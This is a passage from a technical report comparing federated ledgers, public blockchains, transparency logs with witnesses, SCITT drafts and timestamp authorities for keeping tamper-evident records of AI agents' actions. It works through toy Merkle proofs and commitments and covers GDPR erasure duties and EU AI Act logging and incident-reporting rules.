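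The published procedure may also fail to record blocked actions, which are the most interesting ones. It saves an action to the ledger only after approving it, and when an action violates the safety limits, it only sends out a notice before refusing. If the software worked as written, the 14 blocked actions may have no entries of their own.

The measured delay is more useful, at least for a small network. The ledger took 350 to 450 milliseconds per decision, while the agents' reasoning took 900 to 1,200. That delay would hardly matter for an invoice. The transaction rates are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define what it counted. If each of the 50 agents made one decision at a time, a cycle of 1.42 seconds would allow about 35 decisions per second, not the reported 55. With more than 50 agents, proposals began to queue.

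The agents in this experiment were built with LangChain. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the use of Fabric to govern such agents as coarse-grained. Their own recorder logs every action, whereas Jan and colleagues focus on high-impact decisions.

### Fabric compared with a public network

*Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) compared Fabric with Polygon zkEVM, a public layer-2 network that has since closed. In the paper's system, language models helped human experts decide on loans for small businesses. For each decision, the system stored a file off the ledger with the prompt, the model's answer and explanation, and the expert's final choice. It then recorded the file's hash on the ledger.

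Fabric processed 7.56% more transactions per second, and its delay was 6.15% shorter. The paper gives only these percentages, not the actual speeds or delays. The test used evenly spaced traffic and batches of at most ten transactions. Differences this small could easily disappear with other hardware or busier traffic. Sachan and colleagues call the difference marginal compared with the gap between these networks and Ethereum's main chain.

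The two networks also offered different protection. The test used Fabric 2, which has no BFT ordering, so one dishonest orderer could have shown members different histories. For an auditor, that risk would outweigh a 7% speed advantage.

In a second test, the researchers altered between 2% and 18% of the stored files and found that audits took longer as more files were altered. The system keeps one copy of each file in cloud storage and an anonymised copy on IPFS, a network for sharing files. As written, the paper's formula signals tampering only if neither copy matches its hash, so it would miss a change to just one of them. It should signal tampering if either copy fails to match.

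The experiment reveals one practical difference between the networks, which is who could uncover the expert's IP address. The ledger also stores a separate hash of that address, and the paper mentions no secret salt. Without one, an ordinary computer could find the address by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. Anyone could have done this on Polygon, but only members with access could on Fabric.

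### The cost of joining and leaving

Members of a federated ledger pay no fee per record unless they introduce one, but someone has to run the ledger. If each of the seven organisations has one peer and one orderer, the group needs fourteen computers, along with staff to update them, replace keys and respond to failures. The members also need a contract and a way to settle disputes. Anchoring once an hour on Ethereum costs company A about $84 a year at November's fees, so a new federated ledger would be hard to justify on price.

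Privacy, speed and control over membership are better reasons to choose a federated ledger. Even so, Papageorgiou and colleagues note that many blockchain projects never get beyond a pilot. Companies that already share a ledger for orders or insurance claims can add agent records at much lower cost than companies that must set one up.

A member that leaves can keep its copy of the ledger, but it should not just switch off its computers. If three of the seven members do that, the other four can't approve new entries or remove the absent members from the list, because both need five signatures. Members should leave one at a time, each after the others have updated the list. The first departure also reduces the number of dishonest members the ledger can tolerate from two to one, and with fewer than four members it can tolerate none.

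Years after the ledger closes, five former members who still had their keys could produce a new history, because signatures take almost no computing power. Before closing the ledger, the group can prevent this by publishing the final root on a public blockchain and giving copies of the ledger to people outside the group.

A federated ledger is harder for outsiders to rely on for as long as it runs. The data supplier that company A's agent found an hour earlier isn't a member and can't read the entries. Company A could send it the relevant block with the members' signatures, but the supplier would have to decide whether seven organisations chosen by others are independent enough to trust. If they are all company A's business partners, a public blockchain is probably the better place for that record.

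The table compares Ethereum, as an example of a public blockchain, with a seven-member ledger that uses BFT.

| | Public blockchain | Federated ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rewrite an entry | Validators with a third of the stake, who risk losing their deposits; on some smaller chains, a few validators | Five colluding members, or three if the honest members are split |
| Who can halt it | Validators with more than a third of the stake can stop entries from becoming final | Any three members |
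| Who can read it | Anyone | Members and those they admit |
| Delay | 12 seconds for a block, about 16 minutes until it is final | Roughly half a second to a few seconds, with immediate finality |
| Cost | About one cent per anchor in November 2026 | No fee per record by default, but members pay for computers, staff and legal work |
| Governance | Developers propose changes, and those who run the network decide whether to install them | Members vote under a contract |
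| Exit | A company can stop at any time, and its anchors remain while copies of the chain exist | Members must leave in an orderly way and keep their copies, or the ledger may halt |

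## Transparency logs and timestamps as alternatives to a blockchain

Public and federated ledgers need consensus because many parties add entries and must agree on their order. Company A's agent log has only one writer. Its recorder has already logged the 4,200-euro payment as record 61, and outsiders only need to detect whether the company later changes that record. A transparency log, which one organisation runs and outsiders check, can expose such changes without consensus, and this is the main objection to putting audit trails on a blockchain.

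### How Certificate Transparency works

The best-known transparency logs protect websites. A bank's website identifies itself with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files, and a careless authority can give an impostor a valid certificate in the bank's name. Certificate Transparency (CT) puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can find out. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the process:

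1. The authority submits the certificate to a log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate.
3. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack such timestamps.
4. The bank, or a service it hires, reads new entries and looks for certificates that the bank never ordered.

A Certificate Transparency (CT) log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but it makes the certificate hard to keep secret. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) reports that several untrustworthy authorities have lost their trusted status because of CT.

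Certificate Transparency's Merkle trees avoid two mistakes that can let a forger pass off a false record. The log adds different prefixes to records and to pairs of hashes before hashing them, and it leaves an incomplete tree lopsided instead of repeating the last entry to fill it.

### A consistency proof by hand

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log now. A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with all the entries of an older one, in the same order. The toy rule from the payment example is enough to compute a consistency proof. It combines two values by multiplying the first by 7, adding the second, dividing the sum by 97 and keeping the remainder.

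Suppose the log holds payments of 40, 90, 60, 20, 50 and 10 dollars. The first four combine to 23, as before, and the last two combine to 69. Combining 23 and 69 gives a root of 36, which the auditor writes down. The agent then pays 80 dollars, and the operator publishes a new root of 45 along with the helper values 23, 69 and 80.

| The auditor's step | Calculation | Remainder | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
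| Rebuild the old root | 23 × 7 + 69 = 230 | 36 | The root the auditor wrote down |
| Add the new payment | 69 × 7 + 80 = 563 | 78 | |
| Rebuild the new root | 23 × 7 + 78 = 239 | 45 | The root the operator has just published |

The same 23 and 69 go into both roots, so the first six payments must be the same in both versions of the log. If the operator had changed the payment of 90 to 9, the first four payments would combine to 38, and the auditor's first step would give 44 instead of 36. The operator could cheat only by finding other helper values that fit both roots, which is easy under the toy rule but would require finding a collision with SHA-256.

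For a log of *n* entries, a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A proof for a log of 65 million entries therefore needs at most 27 hashes, or 864 bytes.

### Witnesses who countersign the log

A consistency proof doesn't help if the bank and the auditor have been following two different versions of the log from the start. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can defeat CT's checks in this way and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

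Witnesses reduce the need for this trust. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new root, the witness signs it only if a valid consistency proof links the two. One honest witness can show that the version it checked has only grown, but users need signatures from several witnesses to rule out a second version.

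If an auditor accepts a root only when at least 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it, two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least five witnesses sign both, by the same overlap argument as for a federated ledger. Unlike the ledger's members, the witnesses don't have to agree with each other on the next entry. Each only has to refuse to sign a root that conflicts with one it has already signed. If the operator shows one version to seven witnesses and another to the other eight, neither version gets enough signatures and the log stalls.

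The witnesses also have to be independent. Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world host 15 small witness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, is behind the whole network. Witnesses also don't check what the entries contain, so they would countersign a log that included an invented payment.

### Logs that failed

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service, Cert Spotter, raised an alert because the root it computed from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 didn't match the root the operator had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to a single flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator had already signed the faulty root and couldn't find a certificate to match the faulty hash, so it couldn't repair the log and had to stop accepting certificates.

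Seven logs had failed before, all without affecting web users. Browsers required each certificate to come with promises from two to five logs, depending on how long the certificate was valid, so no single failure could disable a website. In one of the earlier cases, DigiCert (2020) shut down its CT2 log because an intruder might have obtained the key that signs its promises.

More logs failed in 2025, mostly because their operators couldn't keep up. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reported that two logs had been unreliable for more than a week and still lacked many certificates that DigiCert had promised to include. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (DeBlasio and Blevins, 2025), DigiCert recommended retiring a third log after an overloaded database apparently lost entries. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025)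 reported unrecoverable errors in a fourth, Yeti 2025.

None of these reports describes a deliberate rewrite, so they are good evidence that monitors catch accidents but weaker evidence that monitors would catch an operator who carefully shows different people different versions of the log.

Company A should wait for the inclusion proof, not just the signed promise, before it treats a record as safe. Let's Encrypt (2025), a nonprofit certificate authority, describes a newer log design that removes the permitted delay between promise and inclusion, costs much less to run and is available more of the time. Company A should also use two logs from different operators, since DigiCert ran all the failed logs named here.

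Filippo Valsorda, who proposed the newer design, took a log offline in January 2026. Its archive remained available for download, but *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda and Ayer, 2026) records Ayer's observation that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Company A should keep its own copies of the proofs and signed roots, because even a planned closure can go slightly wrong.

### Somebody has to read the log

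In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda compares a log that nobody monitors to a backup that nobody restores. Valsorda's example of a working log is the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records a hash of every package version it sees for the Go programming language. The standard download tool checks an inclusion proof for each package, and independent services email developers about new entries under their names.

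A log of agent actions needs readers who can recognise a false entry. Company B could look for payments to itself, and the bank could look for transfers it never made. But nobody outside company A can check an entry about a file on company A's own server.

Company A has to label company B's entries so that company B can find them, but a rival shouldn't be able to read the label. A plain hash of company B's name would be as easy to guess as a hashed invoice amount. Valsorda solves the same problem for email addresses with a verifiable random function. This works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute, but anyone given a proof can check. Company A could give company B only the proof for its own label.

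Monitors also have to check that the root is recent, since an operator could hide new entries by showing them an old root. Monitors can tell how old a root is from the time on the witnesses' signatures. Valsorda's first version lacked this check.

### SCITT and the drafts for agents

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, extends transparency logs from certificates to any signed statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines three roles. An issuer signs a statement, for example that a program passed a security scan. A transparency service checks the signature and its own published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. A relying party, such as a customer or auditor, can check the receipt offline. An issuer can keep a statement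 confidential by registering only its hash.

The architecture requires every service to show everyone the same history, but a service can use protected hardware, consensus or cryptographic proofs to do this. An auditor therefore still has to ask who would notice if a service showed some people a different history.

Registration proves only that the issuer made the statement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements or withhold true ones, and advise relying parties to reject statements without a receipt. This advice could matter a great deal for agents, because if the bank refused payment orders that lacked a receipt, company A would have to register its orders, much as browsers push certificate authorities to use CT.

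The architecture became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in June 2026. None of the proposals for agents has that status. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related documents in late November. Fifteen mention agents in their titles, and one of those is only a notice that its author has abandoned the proposal. All 15 are individual drafts that the working group has not adopted.

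*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) makes company A the issuer and an independent custodian the transparency service. In the first version of the draft, the custodian rejects a record if its sequence number leaves a gap, if it doesn't link to the previous record, or if company A captured it more than five minutes before submitting it. A second version followed in October.

The five-minute rule applies to the time of capture, not the time of the action, so a back-dated approval would still pass, although the gap between its date and its submission would be visible. The rule could also harm honest companies, because a custodian that went offline for an hour would have to reject most of the records from that hour.

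Emirdag uses a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree and writes that this gives the same structural guarantee. The chain does fix each record's position, but it offers no short proof that record 500 is still part of a log with a million entries. An auditor would have to follow every later link or trust the custodian's signature. Emirdag acknowledges that a custodian who colludes with the operator can invent or suppress evidence, and that anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts would not detect it.

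Outside witnesses would address this weakness. In a draft by Mih (2026), the operator keeps its own log and sends signed summaries of it to witnesses, who check that each summary is consistent with the last. This is probably cheaper than hiring a custodian, but the witnesses hold no copies of the records, so company A could still lose or delete the records. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, keeps the hash chain and registers the receipts with a transparency service to expose a second version of the chain or entries missing from its end.

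A company that wants to try a public log today could look at Rekor, which is part of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. Figuera chose Rekor as the first reference log for Sello, and Transparency.dev lists Sigstore among the logs that an early witness network followed. Sello relies on the log to report when it accepted a receipt, but Rekor's second version no longer supplies that time and leaves it to a separate timestamp authority.

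### Timestamps, write-once storage and cloud digests

A timestamp authority is an organisation that signs hashes together with the time. Under RFC 3161, the usual protocol, company A sends the hash of its latest batch. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. It never sees the records, and anyone with its certificate can check the token later.

The auditor has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and the security of its key, since a thief with the key could sign tokens for any date. Even with an honest authority, equivocation can go undetected, because company A could obtain genuine tokens for two versions of its log, just as it could anchor two versions from two blockchain accounts. Sending each root to company B on the same day would make the equivocation detectable.

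Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file for a set period. In the strictest mode of Amazon's S3 storage service, even the account's main administrator can't delete a locked file early without closing the whole account. However, the auditor has to trust the storage provider to enforce the lock.

Some cloud companies sign summaries of the logs they keep for customers. Amazon's CloudTrail records calls to Amazon's own services and can produce an hourly digest file containing hashes of the recent log files and a link to the previous digest. Company A can delete these files but can't forge them without Amazon's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that CloudTrail requires trusting Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. But Amazon is usually neutral in a dispute between companies A and B. The more common problem is that CloudTrail doesn't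 record anything that happens at the bank.

### Amazon's ledger database closes

Amazon once sold a database for this purpose, the Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB). It recorded every change in a hash chain and could prove that a given entry belonged to the chain. In July 2024, Amazon announced that it would end the service on 31 July 2025.

Customers had about a year to export their history, load their data into another database and rewrite the software that used it. Amazon recommended its Aurora PostgreSQL service, an ordinary database without QLDB's built-in proofs. Customers could keep the exported history and recompute its hashes, but they could no longer get the original from Amazon. A customer accused of altering its export would need a hash that someone else had saved before QLDB closed.

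Polygon gave users of its zkEVM network a similar period of notice before closure, so using a blockchain does not by itself protect against a shutdown. Bitcoin and Ethereum are safer than QLDB in this respect because no single company can shut them down.

### How evidence ages

A signature made in 2026 may prove little in 2040, because faster computers and better attacks may by then let someone forge signatures from a key that is safe today. The US standards agency NIST disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a common signature method, after 2013. In February 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit number from a public RSA challenge, and an attacker would break an RSA key of that size by factoring it in the same way.

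Keeping the old public key, as Emirdag requires of custodians, lets an auditor check an old signature. It doesn't help once forgers can produce the same signature. Company A therefore has to renew its timestamps while the old ones are still secure:

*T*₁ = Sign_old(Hash(root), 2026)

*T*₂ = Sign_new(Hash(root ∥ *T*₁), 2031)

Suppose forgers can break the old key by 2035. An auditor in 2036 first checks *T*₂, which has a stronger key. It shows that *T*₁ existed in 2031, when nobody could have forged it, so the auditor can believe the 2026 date in *T*₁. If company A waits until 2036 to renew, the new token can't prove the 2026 date, because the old token might have been forged in 2035.

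A weakening hash function is harder to handle. Before anyone could forge a match, Company A would have to hash the original records again with a stronger function, together with the old tokens. It therefore needs to have kept the records, not just their hashes. The IETF's Evidence Record Syntax, a standard from 2007, covers both kinds of renewal. One new timestamp can cover a Merkle root over millions of records, so the main risk is that Company A forgets to renew.

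Blockchain anchors have an advantage here because the date of a Bitcoin anchor depends on later blocks and the computing work behind them instead of on one authority's signature. But the anchor also contains a hash, and if that hash function is broken, company A has to anchor its records again.

### The Flight Recorder's comparison

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five ways to commit to a log. The table gives their ratings in slightly simpler words.

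| | No anchor | Signed digest | Transparency log | Timestamp authority | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to trust | Operator | Signing key | Log operator | Authority | The chain keeps running |
| Works between organisations | No | If they share the root | Within the log's ecosystem | Within the authority's certificate system | Yes |
| Cost per event | Zero | Negligible | Low | Low | Medium |
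| Agreement needed beforehand | Not applicable | On the signer's key | On the log | On the authority | None |
| Who can verify | Operator | Holders of the public key | Holders of the proof | Holders of the certificate | Anyone with the proof |
| Survives the operator's failure | No | If delivered | If copied elsewhere | If copied elsewhere | The commitment does |

These ratings come from the designers' own analysis, and they acknowledge that they ran no tests against signed digest files or timestamped logs. They describe on-chain anchoring as the only configuration they evaluated that allows neutral verification, but it is also the only one they evaluated that had any outside anchor.

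Some of the differences are smaller than they appear in the table. "Holders of the proof" and "anyone with the proof" are the same people. The "none" under blockchain leaves out the parties' need to know which account sends the anchors. An anchor on Ethereum costs about a cent at November's fees, so "medium" is out of date for a batch of any size. The table also omits witnesses, with which a log's users no longer have to trust the operator alone.

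### Choosing between a log and a blockchain

Supporters of blockchains can argue that a log's operator is free to refuse company A's entries, go out of business or shut the service down. Witnesses can expose a false history but can't force an operator to accept a record. A log also needs independent witnesses, and one team is behind the 15 devices described above. Ethereum already has many independent validators, and two strangers can use it without anyone's permission.

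The argument for logs is that an audit trail has to make tampering detectable but doesn't need a shared order of transactions. An auditor who holds two conflicting roots signed by the same operator has clear evidence of fraud to take to court. Using two logs protects against an operator refusing an entry or a log failing. A log can also publish its root on a blockchain from time to time, which gives its users most of the chain's protection without requiring them to hold cryptocurrency. One draft on the IETF's SCITT page proposes anchoring time proofs in Bitcoin.

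The case for transparency logs is stronger when the companies involved know each other. A public blockchain is still the easier choice for strangers, at least until agents have public logs with witnesses from several unrelated organisations. Even Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a shared transparency log standard for agents as a next step.

Company A could decide with three questions:

1. **Who might dispute the record?** If only its own managers and internal auditors would, a hash chain in write-once storage is enough, provided that someone outside the IT department regularly receives the latest hash.
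2. **Whom can the parties agree on in advance?** Companies A and B can name two timestamp authorities or a witnessed log in their contract, and company A can send each root to company B as well. A group that already shares a federated ledger can use that. Parties who have never met should use a public blockchain.
3. **How fast do they need the proof?** A timestamp authority can usually answer within about a second, and Valsorda's log can publish a new root every second. An anchor on Ethereum takes about 16 minutes to become final. If an agent deals with strangers and can't wait, it can get a timestamp before it acts and anchor the same root on a blockchain afterwards.

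## Privacy, erasure and legal duties

Company A's record of the 4,200-euro payment names the finance manager who approved it. Suppose the manager leaves the company and asks it to delete their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, but company A has published a root computed from that record, and nobody can edit the ledger that holds the root.

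The right to erasure has exceptions. Company A may keep data it needs to fulfil a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim, so the manager can't have the approval deleted during a dispute over the invoice. EU anti-money-laundering rules also require banks to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. Once such reasons no longer apply, the company has to delete the data or make it anonymous, even if nobody asks.

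*Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, 7 July 2026) explains how these duties apply to ledgers. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the April 2025 draft. Under the guidelines, a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, or assume that it needs the data for as long as the ledger exists.

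### When a hash counts as personal data

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people, not companies as such. It may not cover the amount company A paid company B, but it does cover the finance manager's name and the account number of a supplier who is a sole trader.

The EDPB treats a hash of personal data as personal data, even if the company added a secret salt before hashing. Once the company deletes the salt, the hash should no longer be linkable to the person, provided that nobody else has the salt and the hash function remains secure. Hashes made without a salt or secret key are generally unsuitable for a public blockchain, because outsiders can test guesses against them.

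In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. By that reasoning, a salted hash could be personal data for company A, which holds the salt, but not for an Ethereum validator. This may help the validator, but company A keeps all its duties.

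The guidelines don't cover Merkle roots. A root over 100 records is less directly linked to the finance manager than a hash of one record, because connecting the root to the manager requires the record and seven helper hashes. But company A has all of these, so the cautious course is to treat the root as personal data until the company has deleted the means of making that connection.

The address of the account that sends the anchors is also personal data when others can link it to a person, as they could if a freelancer anchored an agent's log from their own account. Deleting the log wouldn't remove that address from the chain.

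### Who is responsible

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Company A is the controller of its agent's log, even if others run the ledger, because it chooses what to record and where to anchor it.

Whether the people who run the ledger are controllers as well depends on what they do. According to the EDPB, someone who only checks a transaction's format and the sender's ability to make it might not be a controller. Someone who chooses which transactions go into a block, or takes part in a decision to split the chain, may be a controller or joint controller. The board encourages such operators of public blockchains to form a consortium or another legal entity to act as the controller. Such an entity is hard to imagine for Ethereum, where anyone with enough ether can become a validator. Company A also has no practical way to sign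 contracts with all the validators on how they handle the data or transfer it outside Europe.

A federated ledger makes complying with data protection law easier. The seven members in the earlier example would probably be joint controllers, and their contract could name the member that answers erasure requests and require the others to delete their copies. A new member from outside Europe could sign the EU's standard clauses on data transfers before it connects a computer.

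The EDPB therefore tells organisations to prefer permissioned ledgers and to document their reasons if they choose anything else. It kept this preference in its report on the public consultation (EDPB, 2026), and classed claims that the guidelines "ban public blockchains" as unrelated to their substance.

Under the guidelines, however, a company should use a public blockchain only if at least one of its purposes requires public access. Company A can make that case for an agent that buys from strangers, but it would struggle to do so for its dealings with company B, because a timestamp authority can date the same root without publishing it.

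### Deleting a record from a permanent log

Designs that send only a root to the ledger keep the content elsewhere, so company A can delete the payment record from its storage. But the bank and company B may have copies, sent in case company A lost its own. Company A would normally have to tell them about the erasure, and each may have its own legal reason to keep the data.

The data left in a log after a deletion can still identify someone. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details of each event but leave the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable. If only one manager was on duty at 10:02, an approval logged at that time identifies that manager even after the company has deleted the name.

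Deleting the salt along with the manager's name prevents the hash from being matched to the name, without altering the chain. The guidelines are inconsistent about this method. One passage recommends putting keyed hashes on a chain as a form of proof, while a later one advises against registering hashed personal data there at all. The method fails if anyone kept the salt, so company A should share the salt for the manager's name only when a dispute requires it, even if company B already holds the salt for the amount.

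The EDPB's third suggestion, after encryption and hashing, is a cryptographic commitment. The best schemes hide a value even from someone with unlimited computing power. In a simplified version, the company picks a secret random number *r*, computes 2^*m* × 3^*r* for an amount *m*, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. An amount of 4 with *r* = 2 gives 16 × 9 = 144, which leaves 6. An amount of 7 with *r* = 3 gives 128 × 27 = 3,456, which also leaves 6. Every amount from 0 to 10 gives 6 with some value of *r*, so once the company has deleted the amount and *r*, no one can learn anything from the published 6 about which of these amounts it used.

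This secrecy weakens the proof. Dividing 2^8 by 23 leaves a remainder of 3, and anyone who knows the exponent 8 can work out the *r* that fits any amount. A dishonest company could claim it had committed to 7 instead of 4. Real schemes use numbers so large that nobody can find the exponent today, but a powerful enough quantum computer could. A perfectly hiding commitment is therefore better for recording a person's name than an amount that might be disputed.

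Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. The EDPB still counts encrypted data as personal data and warns that the protection ends if someone breaks the cipher or has already copied the key. Company A should therefore also delete the encrypted files it can reach and should never put them on a ledger.

When a company deletes content, it puts a marker record, sometimes called a tombstone, in its place. The marker shows what the company deleted, when, why and on whose authority. It also keeps the old hash, so the rest of the log can still be checked. In the toy chain of payments, the links were 40, 79, 31 and 43. If the company deletes the payment of 90, a checker can no longer derive 79 from 40, but can take 79 from the marker and confirm that 79 × 7 + 60 leaves 31.

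A dishonest operator could erase an embarrassing approval and cite data protection as the reason. Anchoring the marker would show roughly when the erasure happened, and requiring a signature from someone outside the team that runs the agent would make such abuse harder. For data that is wrong rather than expired, the EDPB accepts that adding a later entry to cancel the first may sometimes be enough. The first entry stays visible, so this doesn't satisfy a duty to erase.

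In a redactable chain, an authorised party can replace an old entry without changing its hash. Such chains use a chameleon hash, which works like an ordinary hash unless you hold a secret. The holder of the secret can easily find different inputs with the same hash. In the toy commitment, the secret is the exponent 8. Someone who knows it can change the amount from 4 to 7 and *r* from 2 to 3, and the commitment will still equal the published 6.

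This nearly defeats the purpose of an audit trail, because if company A holds the secret, the log is no evidence against company A. Seven members could split the secret so that five have to cooperate to use it. But a rewrite by those five would be harder to detect than on an ordinary federated ledger, because even a root saved by an outsider would still match. The old data would also survive in any copy that a member failed to update. Bitcoin and Ethereum have no such function, so company A could use it only on a federated ledger.

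For an agent's log, the best combination is probably to keep content off the ledger, give each personal field its own salt, and anchor a marker for every deletion.

### Opening three events out of a thousand

An auditor who investigates one payment shouldn't have to read everything else the agent did that week. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so that an operator can open three events out of a thousand and keep the other 997 closed. The keys come from a hierarchy:

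*K_t* = HKDF(*master*, *epoch_id_t*)

*k_{t,i}* = HKDF(*K_t*, *event_id_i*)

HKDF is a standard function that derives many keys from one secret, and nobody can feasibly recover the secret from those keys. The company keeps one master secret. It derives each batch key *K_t* from this secret and the batch's identifier, and each event key *k_{t,i}* from the batch key and the event's identifier.

Suppose the auditor wants to see the invoice check, the approval and the payment, which are events 59, 60 and 61 in the first batch of 100. Company A derives the three event keys and hands them over with the encrypted events, their records and the inclusion proofs. The auditor decrypts each event, checks it against the hash in its record, and verifies the inclusion proof. The auditor can't use these keys to decrypt event 62, because they can't be used to work out the batch key. Without any keys, the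 auditor could still check that a record belongs to the batch, but couldn't read the event's details.

Anyone who obtains the batch key can derive all 100 event keys, and anyone with the master secret can open every batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme protects the other events in a cooperative audit but not if a court orders the company to surrender the batch key. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs as future work, which could let a company prove that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event.

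The key hierarchy also complicates erasure. Deleting one event key doesn't erase the event, because the company can derive the key again from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore advise destroying or re-encrypting the batch's key material. But under their formula, anyone with the master secret can derive the batch key again too. Destroying the master secret would make the whole log unreadable, unless the company first re-encrypted everything it wanted to keep.

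Giving each event its own random key would solve this, since the company could destroy one key without affecting the other events. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 events would take up 3.2 megabytes. No single key would decrypt a whole batch, although a court could still demand all the keys. The company would also need to salt the hash of each unencrypted event and destroy the salt along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. In their view, that depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention policy.

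### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

Data protection law limits how long a company may keep records, but the EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for some of them. Its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk.

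The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk rules. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, usually the agent's operator.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
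| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The deployer keeps the automatically generated logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

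*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that make it possible to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and that support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or blockchains, or require logs to be tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues confirm the lack of a tamper-evidence requirement, although they would benefit from one.

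TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains and Merkle roots as its product's way of meeting the article's requirements. A company may find these useful, but it can comply without them. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack* gives the retention period for logs as six months, rising to ten years for high-risk systems. Article 19, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems' logs and contains no ten-year period. The mistake may come from Article 18, which requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years.

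Sharif's draft requires two records per action for high-risk systems, but this is likewise the draft's own rule. An article by Claw Times makes a better argument for tamper evidence. It concedes that Article 12 doesn't use the word "tamper-proof" but points out that a deployer may later have to show that nobody altered the logs. That is a reason to protect the logs, but it doesn't create a legal duty to use a particular technology.

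The six-month minimum doesn't override data protection law. Article 19 allows other EU or national law to set a different period, and mentions data protection law in particular. A company that keeps logs for longer therefore needs a separate justification for keeping the personal data in them.

### Reporting an incident

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents* gives the general deadline as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days for certain cases, including disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, the limit is ten days. If the provider's group also developed the underlying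 general-purpose model, the report usually goes to the EU's AI Office instead.

Read literally, the duty in Article 73 may cover almost nothing yet. The article has applied since August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems are among those postponed to December 2027 and later, and the exemption for existing systems reduces its reach further. Providers would still be unwise to rely on that literal reading after a death.

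Other EU laws already impose reporting deadlines, as Brömme explains. Under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive applied through national laws, organisations in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and, generally, a final report within a month. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has set the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for makers of digital products who learn of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident.

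An anchored log can help because these deadlines depend on when the company found out. If company A anchors an alert at 10:05, it can later show that the alert existed by then and which steps followed. The anchor can also count against the company if it reported late. Under Article 73, providers must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. If a provider anchored hashes of its software and configuration before the incident, they would help show whether it had complied.

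Brömme rejects the label "compliance engine" for such a system. The system can't decide whether an incident is reportable or who must report it, and it doesn't replace the report.

### Evidence in court

Laws on electronic records mostly deal with admissibility, which is whether a court may consider the evidence, rather than whether the court will believe it. They sometimes add a presumption that the other side has to disprove.

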